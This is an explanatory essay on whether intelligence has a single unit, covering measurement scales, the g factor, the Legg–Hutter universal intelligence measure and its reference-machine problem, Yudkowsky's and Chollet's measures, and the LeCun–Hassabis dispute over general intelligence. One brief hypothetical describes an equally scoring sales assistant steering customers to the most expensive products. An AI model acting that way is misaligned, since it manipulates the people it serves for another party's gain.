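# Whether intelligence has a single unit, and whether general AI systems would be identical or diverse

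## What a unit of intelligence would have to be

Researchers and companies compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with each other and with people by giving them tests and counting the correct answers. Two questions underlie these comparisons. One is whether intelligence has a single unit, as length has the metre, so that a single number could represent how much of it any person, animal or machine has. The other is whether general AI systems, which handle a wide range of tasks, will become alike as they grow more capable or stay different.

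People already make claims that depend on whether intelligence has a unit. Pressman (2017) reported in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* that Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese technology company SoftBank, predicted a computer with 1,000 times the IQ of the average human. Seven years later, Daniel (2024) reported in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* that Son was speaking of a machine 10,000 times smarter than a human. Such figures mean nothing without a unit and a zero. Whether AI systems would be identical or diverse also matters in practice. If all superintelligences (systems far beyond human ability) will think alike, a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, and a second system is a poor check on the first.

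Arguments about a unit of intelligence often treat three separate claims as one: that a single scale can rank all systems, that the steps of this scale are equal, and that systems high on the scale resemble each other. The third claim does not follow from the first two. Height, for example, has a unit and a true zero, but tall people have little in common besides their height.

### Order, equal steps and a true zero

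The vocabulary of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members could not agree on what measurement was. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed sorting scales by how all their numbers can be changed without losing information.

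An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other increasing series of numbers would work as well. An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is set by convention, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length or the Kelvin temperature scale, has equal steps and a true zero. "Twice as much" has a meaning only on a ratio scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard warning that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the two temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of 1.63; in kelvins they are 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.10. Son's figure of 1,000 has the same problem. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 by convention. If they had set it at 0, no information would be lost, but 1,000 times the average would be 0.

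Exam marks are counts, so 6 correct answers are 50% more than 4, but that does not mean 50% more ability. Suppose Ann scores 6 out of 10 and Ben scores 4, and Ann also answered correctly the four questions Ben got right. If the exam had ten more questions that both found easy, the marks would be 16 and 14, and Ann's lead would be 14%. If it instead left out the four questions both got right, the marks would be 2 and 0, which have no ratio. Ann's relative lead depends on which questions are included, even when neither she nor Ben has learned or forgotten anything.

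It is also doubtful whether the steps between marks are equal. Psychometricians, who study mental tests, often use an item response model, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a person's ability and a task's difficulty. In the most common version, ability rises with the logarithm of the odds of success. On tasks of equal difficulty, going from 50% to 59% correct then takes a gain of 0.36 units, while going from 90% to 99% takes 2.40, more than six times as much. But these units are equal only because of the curve the model assumes, and a different curve would space the same people differently while keeping their order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classes a leaderboard rank as ordinal and an item response score as interval, and keeps the ratio scale for things like training time, energy use and parameter count. Stevens himself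 was unsure how to class test scores. His 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval, with a question mark.

Physics had a similar difficulty with temperature. Thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most uniformly until someone picks a standard fluid, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning before that. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks for AI) is like the fluid, because equal steps in its score correspond to equal steps of intelligence only if someone chooses it as the standard.

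Another way of getting equal steps relies less on convention. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that when two attributes together produce an effect, as temperature and pressure determine the volume of a gas, the order of the effects is enough to construct equal steps for both attributes, provided that order is regular enough. For tests, the two attributes would be a system's ability and a task's difficulty, and the effect would be the rate of success. One condition is that a system that does better than another on one task must not do worse on any other.

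AI systems routinely break this condition, and Perrier concludes that a single linear scale for capability might not exist. For example, if one system scores 9 out of 10 in algebra and 3 in law, and another scores 4 and 8, their totals are equal. Counting algebra double puts the first system ahead by 21 to 16, while counting law double puts the second ahead by 20 to 15. No measurement can settle which weighting is right. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that this is because the word "intelligence" both describes and evaluates, and choosing tasks also means choosing what is worth doing well.

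A unit can still rest on agreement, as horsepower did. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose anchoring AI scores to the whole human population. If a share *p* of the world's people would succeed at a task, its level is −log *p*. In base 10, one person in a hundred can do a level-2 task, and one in ten thousand can do a level-4 task. They estimate *p* by prompting a language model to extrapolate from school and reasoning tests, and they adjust the base for each ability. They call the result a ratio scale, and it has the form of one, because level 0 is a task at which everybody succeeds. But going from level 2 to level 4 doubles the logarithm of a task's rarity among humans, and the system that performs the level-4 task need not have twice as much of anything inside it. A task that no human can do has *p* = 0 and no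 finite level, so the scale ends before the range where Son's machine would be. The proposal also has 18 scales, one for each kind of ability or knowledge, and no unit for intelligence as a whole.

Stevens thought that psychologists could manage without a zero point for intelligence, because the differences between people are small compared with the amount everyone has. That is reasonable when comparing humans, but much less so when the comparison ranges from a pocket calculator to a system better than any expert.

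### What correlated scores contain

The main reason to believe in one scale despite all this is that scores on different tests often rise and fall together. A correlation measures how closely they do so, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line). When all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. They often explain it by a latent variable, a quantity they infer from the scores because nobody can observe it, such as "ability". The general factor, or *g*, is the single latent variable that best summarises a positive manifold. A related tool, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

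Suppose a group of people or systems takes ten tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescale each test to a variance of 1, so that the total is 10. By symmetry the first principal component weights all the tests equally, and its share of the variance is

(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.55, or 55%.

The other nine components each account for 5% of the differences. The first therefore accounts for eleven times as much as any other, but still leaves out nearly half of the differences. Much of its share is also automatic, since it would still be 28% with correlations of only 0.2, and 10% with none.

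The 55% also does not identify a cause. A single ability behind all ten tests could produce these correlations, but so could a large pool of small, unrelated skills. If each test draws on a random half of the pool, any two tests share about half of the skills they use and correlate at about 0.5. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that factor analysis, the standard method for finding latent variables, can show that a common cause is possible but cannot rule out other causal structures. Using *g* as shorthand for the correlations is harmless, but *g* then does not explain them.

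A component score does not supply the missing unit either. Its zero is the average of the group that took the tests, and its step is the spread of that group, so adding twenty weak models changes everybody's score. Romero and colleagues object to scales built on populations of AI models because the population changes too fast to serve as a reference. Many AI benchmarks do not estimate a latent variable at all. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, they often just average accuracy over tasks, which means the weights are chosen without being discussed.

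### Realists and pluralists

The weight a researcher gives that 55% depends partly on what they think intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two views. Intelligence realism holds that intelligence is a single, universal capacity measurable in all systems. On this view, one computational process constitutes intelligence, science can discover that process, and systems can be ranked by how well they approximate it. Intelligence pluralism holds that there are several capacities with no common measure, that each makes sense only in its own context, and that ranking unlike systems is impossible or meaningless. The two views are ends of a spectrum. A researcher may, for example, believe in one universal process but test each domain separately because no universal test works yet.

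Language models improve smoothly as developers add parameters and training data, but realists and pluralists interpret these scaling results differently. Realists take improvement on many tasks at once as a sign that models are converging on a universal algorithm, and they attribute the remaining failures to engineering. Pluralists take the results as evidence that developers have become good at optimising for human-made benchmarks. A model that produces correct sums may not be doing arithmetic in the sense that a person does, and a pass-or-fail threshold in the scoring may explain why an ability seems to appear suddenly.

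According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists worry mainly about a superintelligence that surpasses humans in all domains, and look for general methods of controlling it. Pluralists, in their account, give priority to distinct harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and favour rules for each application. These views of risk seem less closely tied to views of intelligence than the definitions suggest. A system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would be dangerous whether or not intelligence is one thing, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers take both kinds of risk seriously.

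Against realism, pluralists bring up the desert ant. It finds its way home over featureless ground by path integration: it keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled and computes the way back. In a forest full of obstacles this would be a terrible method, and navigating by landmarks wins. So either there is no best algorithm, or what is best depends on the place, and then it is not universal. Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description which human observers lay over the ant's behaviour, and that the ant has no such problem. (The paper at this point has the ants following chemical gradients instead, which does not help its example.)

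The ant example is a weaker objection to a single unit of intelligence than pluralists suppose. It shows that nobody can rank navigators without first deciding how much weight to give deserts and forests. Any such weighting produces a ranking, and realists such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter build a weighting of environments into their definition of intelligence. The dispute is then over whether any weighting is better justified than the others.

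If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, as pluralists hold, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that pluralists ask instead how dangerous an agent is to other agents, how efficient it is or how innovative it is. But comparing agents in these ways also requires scales. The argument from different niches is also weaker for language models than for ants and corvids, because two language models can take the same exam under the same conditions.

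Even if realism were true, it would not determine whether advanced systems end up alike. Realists expect different implementations of the universal process, and two systems can fall equally short of an optimum in quite different ways.

### Five ways for two systems to be the same

Two AI systems can be "the same" in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network), their ability profiles (separate scores for separate abilities), their representations (the patterns of internal activity that encode an input), their answers and errors, or their goals. Equal overall scores don't guarantee that two systems are the same in any of these ways.

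If you reorder the units within a layer of a neural network and move their connections with them, the weights change position but the network computes exactly what it did before. Profiles can also differ when totals are equal, as with the algebraist and the lawyer above, whose strengths were almost opposite.

Two networks can perform the same task perfectly but represent it differently. For example, one network might add hours on a clock by encoding each hour as a point on a circle and rotating, while another uses a separate unit for every hour and a stored table of sums. Both would always be right, but a researcher who looked inside them would find little in common.

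Two models that each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly may get the same 50 right, or opposite halves, so that together they cover the whole test. If their successes were independent, they would share about 25 correct answers. Higher scores leave less room for difference. Two models that each get 90 right must share at least 80 correct answers, regardless of how they acquired their knowledge. Some of the agreement between strong systems therefore follows from their scores alone, and better evidence of similarity is whether they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers.

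If each question on a test has only one right answer, all test-takers with perfect scores must give the same answers, but they can still have different goals. Two sales assistants could both get a perfect score on an exam about a shop's products, even if one steers customers to the products that suit them and the other to the most expensive ones.

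## A single formula for every agent: the Legg–Hutter measure and its rivals

If no measurement can settle how much algebra should count relative to law, one option is to count every possible task and use a mathematical formula to set the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried this in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically, so that the result would apply equally to a fly, a person or a learning algorithm.

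### Building the formula

The formula describes an agent only by its inputs and outputs. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which two coins are tossed and the player wins them by guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two heads is better and wins 64% of the time, and an agent that can learn will switch to it after some rounds. Because the formula ignores how the agent works inside, a gigantic table of stored answers would score as well as a clever algorithm that made the same choices.

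The next term is V, the total reward an agent can expect in one environment. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how many cycles are counted. Suppose a steady agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

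The set E contains every environment within that limit that a computer program could simulate, including games with random elements such as coin tosses. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that a program couldn't simulate the physical universe. A wider set would include environments with no finite description, and no computer could test an agent in those.

Because E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. Equal weights over all possible problems would also be useless, because by the no-free-lunch theorem every method would then do equally well on average. Legg and Hutter take their weights from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits, but its next number is 58. Test makers mark 10 as correct because the rule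 behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents for reasoning in this way.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment μ on some chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. Every additional bit halves the weight. An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is then

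Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summed over all environments μ in E.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and specifying the rules of chess takes a fairly long program. An agent that just keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It starts from the same weights, revises them as it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank, but they thought some learning algorithms might beat us because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

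A high score is weak evidence of how well an agent will perform in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start without the knowledge of roads that a system built for driving has.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the bigger problem is that there is no general way to compute K. If you find a 500-bit program that produces an environment, you know that K is at most 500. To rule out a shorter program, you would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of them never stop. There is no general way to distinguish those from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity.

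### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The dependence on a reference machine is more troublesome, and two environments are enough to show it. Agent A earns 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose that on some machine the shortest programs for the two environments are 1 bit and 3 bits long. The weights are then 1/2 and 1/8, and A wins:

A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.475
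B: 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.25

On another machine the lengths might be 3 bits and 1 bit. The agents behave exactly as before, but now B wins:

A: 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.2125
B: 1/8 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4375

Machines differ in which environments have short programs and therefore count for more. Legg and Veness (2011) illustrate this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by comparing two programming languages. A machine that resembles Lisp gives more weight to environments built from lists, while one that resembles Prolog gives more weight to environments with logical rules.

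The choice of machine has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through a translator, so changing machines changes K by at most the translator's length. For a string of a trillion digits, a few hundred bits hardly matter. But Υ puts K in an exponent, so a change of *c* bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2^*c*. The example above needed two bits, which is a factor of four, and a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

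Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, and hence a large weight, while every other environment keeps some weight. The resulting weights still satisfy the formal requirements for a universal set. An AIXI that starts from them will follow the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, because deviating risks losing all future reward. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because it would have to deviate to find out.

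On the original measure, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter can also lower AIXI's score by leaving AIXI unchanged and changing the machine used for scoring, so that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, for example, while the best agents score at least 0.999. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scoring machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

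Leike and Hutter prove that when E contains all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Such an agent would rank higher on every machine, whatever the weights. The proof works because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes a rival at the first point where they act differently. Without weights, the measure therefore ranks no agent above any other.

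### Replies to the problem

These machines are contrived, so one could object that the measure should use a natural machine. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define one without relying on taste. If unnatural computers are hard to emulate, a process in which computers emulate each other at random should spend most of its time on natural ones, and the long-run frequencies would provide a neutral weighting. Müller proved that no such stable frequencies exist for the set of all computers. He suspected that any other attempt would fail too, though restricting the set might remove some of the arbitrariness.

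Another proposal is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine. This leaves open which machine is the standard, and it may still allow the rigged machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine's programs on the rigged one takes about 10 extra bits if the tiny reward is set at 0.001. The translator in the other direction has to contain the favoured policy, but that is short if the policy is "do nothing".

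Legg and Veness gave a practical reply, which was to pick a simple machine and see whether the results were sensible. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added an instruction for randomness. Instead of computing K, they generated programs from random bits. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a given program, so the sampling automatically gives short programs more weight. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and averaged each agent's reward over 10,000 samples, or fewer for the slowest agent. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as the two researchers had expected, with random choice at the bottom, then simple averaging and several standard learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, at the top. The order stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols and the layout of the machine's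 tape.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. All the variants were still forms of BF, and Legg and Veness describe the result as one data point. Several of the agents were also refinements of others on the list, and a refinement should beat the original on almost any machine. Agents with different strengths, like A and B, are harder to compare. Even on the single machine, MC-AIXI's rank depended on trial length, because it learned slowly and did relatively worse in short trials.

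The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in the 1990s, replaces Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a quantity that is computable because it counts running time as well as program length. Its questions resemble those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences reach 14. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter object that the test-taker only watches and predicts, and never has to act or explore.

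Another option is to restrict the environments. Leike and Hutter note that their trap does not work where every mistake can be undone and the agent cares about a long enough future. The agent can then explore without lasting harm, and AIXI approaches the best possible performance whatever its initial weights. This helps AIXI more than it helps the measure, since someone must still weight the remaining environments to compare ordinary agents. The restriction also excludes the real world, where many mistakes cannot be undone.

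Smaller sets of environments have their own bias. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that used environments with only three, six or nine states and random connections between them. People did no better than a simple table-based learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a random structure that suits algorithms. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) claims that an AI which combined the abilities of existing systems would outperform any single person on average across all possible problems. Even if that is true, few people would call the system more intelligent for that reason, which suggests that we do not want all possible problems to count.

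*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts that performance across many environments is a good basis for a measure, but argues that Occam's razor does not justify the weights. I.Q. tests do reward simple answers, as Legg and Hutter say. But a principle of reasoning cannot establish whether the environments that agents actually meet are the ones with short programs on a particular machine, because that is a question of fact.

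### Intelligence in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure that looks at results instead of environments. In *Optimization*, a blog post from 2008, he suggests listing all possible outcomes and finding the share that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the more powerful the agent. Taking the logarithm gives a number of bits:

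optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has a power of log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. Hitting a target half that size takes one more bit.

The number of bits depends on what the agent wants. Eight books can stand on a shelf in 40,320 orders. If someone wants them in alphabetical order and puts them that way, the result scores 15.3 bits. If the person was trying to sort them by colour, and half of all orders would have been at least as good, the same order scores 1 bit. Yudkowsky answers that observers can infer preferences from behaviour if they favour simple preferences over elaborate ones, which again relies on Occam's razor.

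It also depends on a measure over outcomes, which sets how much each possibility counts. The figure of 15.3 bits treats all orders as equally likely. If the removal men had packed the books so that they came out of the box in alphabetical order a quarter of the time, the same achievement would count as 2 bits. Counting the orders is a reasonable default for books on a shelf. A commenter asked Yudkowsky how to choose a measure for real problems, where the possibilities are continuous and can't be counted.

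Another commenter compared writing ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ with writing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only all zeros and all ones satisfy the first task, so it is worth 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The song is worth fewer because there are many pleasant songs. Yet a few lines of code can do the first task, while composing is hard. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because we see the short program at once, and that it would be harder than the song for someone who had to guess whole sequences blindly. That is correct, but it means that the bits measure how rare a result is, not how much intelligence it takes to find it.

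If a measure of intelligence ignored effort, the best method would usually be to try every possibility. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as efficient optimisation, and suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By this standard evolution is stupid, because it took billions of years to produce its designs. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing makes little sense. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes him as wanting a production function, which gives a system's output on a particular task for every combination of inputs and features. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves for any amount of flour, ovens and labour. A translation program's might give the quality of the translation for any amount of computing time, memory and training text, which would also show how much each extra unit of memory would help.

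Dividing bits by operations can hide a difference in design that a production function would show, as Yudkowsky's own example illustrates. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But someone guessing at random needs about a trillion tries for a 40-bit result and about a trillion trillion for an 80-bit one, so the second mind is probably far better designed.

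A production function does not give a single number. If one system is better with little computing time and another with a lot, their curves cross, much as MC-AIXI fell behind in short trials and led in long ones. Economists can use market prices to add up different inputs and outputs, but Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the valuing to the market, so the method could not measure how intelligent the market itself is. He also doubted that ideas and memories come in interchangeable units, as flour does. He conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

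Legg and Hutter leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But their measure does reward agents that learn from little data, which is the main criterion in the next proposal.

### Skill per unit of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. With enough examples, a program could master any video game just by looking up the most similar past situation and repeating what worked. OpenAI Five beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but once the public could play against it, players who were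 not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated scope of tasks, given its built-in knowledge (its "priors"), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases this as the speed of acquiring skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed.

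In Chollet's scheme, the system under test trains on a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for that task, which then faces new situations. The skill program's score counts as evidence about the system that produced it, much as a good chess program is evidence of its programmer's intelligence and not of its own. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge of a board game and reach the same level, one after 1,000 games and the other after 10,000. The faster learner is ten times as efficient. If its developers had also given it a table of strong openings, some of the credit would belong to them, and the table would have to be converted into the same unit as the games. Chollet's unit is program length, as in Kolmogorov complexity, and he assumes one fixed universal machine, so his measure depends on a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does.

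A measure of intelligence also needs a fixed scope, which is why Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so one could extract a general factor of fitness, but it would not predict how they would do on Venus. He calls the preference for one scope over another "entirely subjective". He chooses tasks that matter to humans, and proposes tests that presuppose only the knowledge he considers innate in humans, namely basic ideas of objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and geometry. His ARC benchmark is meant to be such a test.

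A test like this can only compare systems whose prior knowledge is known and similar, and Chollet accepts that systems which start with more knowledge should not take it. This seriously restricts its use for language models, because it is hard to establish what a model trained on much of the public internet has already encountered. Learning speed also may not be what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet does not claim that it does. He offers his definition as a useful guide for research and expects other definitions to be valid in other contexts.

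### What has to be fixed first

Each of these measures gives a number only after someone makes a choice that the agents' behaviour does not determine. Legg and Hutter's measure requires a reference machine. Yudkowsky's requires a preference ordering and a measure over outcomes. Hanson's requires a task and a list of inputs, plus prices if the result must be a single number. Chollet's requires a scope of tasks and a common unit for knowledge and experience.

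Choosing a different reference machine, preference ordering or scope can change which of two agents ranks higher. The metre is also a convention, but converting metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

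## Whether any intelligence is general: the LeCun–Hassabis dispute

An intelligence test could cover whatever humans can do. This scope would leave out very little if human intelligence were general, meaning that people can learn practically anything. In the winter of 2025–26, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, was about to leave Meta, and Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Their argument concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks.

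LeCun made his remarks in December 2025 on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, in *EP20* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said that people are bad at chess ("We suck") because playing well means searching a huge tree of possible moves, and they do not have enough memory for that.

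Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he wrote that such a system can in theory learn "anything computable" given enough time, memory and data, and he counted human brains and today's large AI models as roughly this kind of system. He was impressed that humans had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

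Much of this disagreement is about words. LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence, according to Columbia Engineering's report on one of his talks. At Davos in January, he and Hassabis agreed that current language models were not a path to it (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis thought in May that AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun denied that language models were intelligent and defined intelligence as "what you do when you don't know". That definition is close to Hassabis's idea of generality, since most people would call a mind general if it could handle unfamiliar problems.

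"Universal" and "general" mean different things. A universally intelligent agent would act well in every computable environment, as Hutter's AIXI is supposed to do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats universal intelligence as a theoretical limit, beyond even an AI that far surpasses humans at virtually everything. A general agent in Hassabis's sense only has to be able to learn any computable task eventually.

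LeCun had given a more detailed argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He imagined a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its fibres, about a million of them, in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which suits a world where neighbouring points usually belong together. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart.

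This is a good argument that the visual cortex is specialised, but a weaker argument that people are. A scientist with a long recording of the scrambled signals could work out where each fibre belongs, because fibres from neighbouring points tend to be active at the same time. People can therefore use reasoning to solve a problem that their visual system cannot, and Hassabis's examples, science and aircraft, are also products of reasoning.

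LeCun also counts possible functions. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a function assigns yes or no to every pattern of activity. Two fibres have four patterns, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible functions. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions, and the visual cortex can compute only a minute fraction of them. (The interview transcript gives 2^1,000,000 for both the patterns and the functions.)

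The same is true of any physical device. A program of *n* bits can take at most 2^*n* forms, so a machine that could be set up for any of these functions would need 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If nothing could count as general by this standard, it is a poor reason for calling humans in particular specialised. Almost all of the functions also have no pattern, so the shortest way to describe one is to list every answer. LeCun replies that we may be failing to notice patterns too. For example, we can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas, but the motion of its molecules might have a strong structure that we are not built to perceive. That is possible, although people have often used instruments to detect things their senses missed, such as radio waves.

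### Why no method wins on every problem

LeCun and three co-authors then set out the position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that humans are good only at the range of tasks that mattered for their survival, and do not notice the tasks outside it. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him. They answer Hassabis that humans are neither universal nor general, because finite memory, time and attention limit them to a small fraction of all possible problems.

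Their main mathematical argument is the no-free-lunch theorem, which is easy to check in a small case. There are four functions *f* that assign 0 or 1 to each of two inputs, *a* and *b*. A learner sees *f*(*a*) and predicts *f*(*b*) by one of two rules, "it is the same" or "it is the opposite".

| *f*(*a*) | *f*(*b*) | "Same" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
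| 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each rule is right on two of the four functions, and so is guessing 0 every time. More data would not help, because if we add a third input, *c*, exactly two functions fit any given values of *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*), and they give different values for *f*(*c*). However many inputs the learner has seen, half of the remaining functions give 0 for the next one and half give 1.

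Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that AGI is infeasible if "general" means able to do anything computable. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more carefully that no learner is general independently of the tasks it will face, and that anyone who claims otherwise has already assumed some structured distribution of tasks.

But the theorem gives all four functions equal weight, and in the real world some may be more common than others. If *f*(*b*) equals *f*(*a*) in nine cases out of ten, "same" is right 90% of the time and "opposite" 10%. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) examines how far real data depart from the theorem's assumption. If you choose a string of bits at random, with every string equally likely, the chance that some program more than ten bits shorter can produce it is below one in a thousand. Real datasets, by contrast, are highly compressible, so they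 contain regularities that a learner can use. These regularities also seem to carry over from one field to another. Engineers designed convolutional networks for images, but the paper finds that the networks' preference for simple patterns also suits tables of data unrelated to images.

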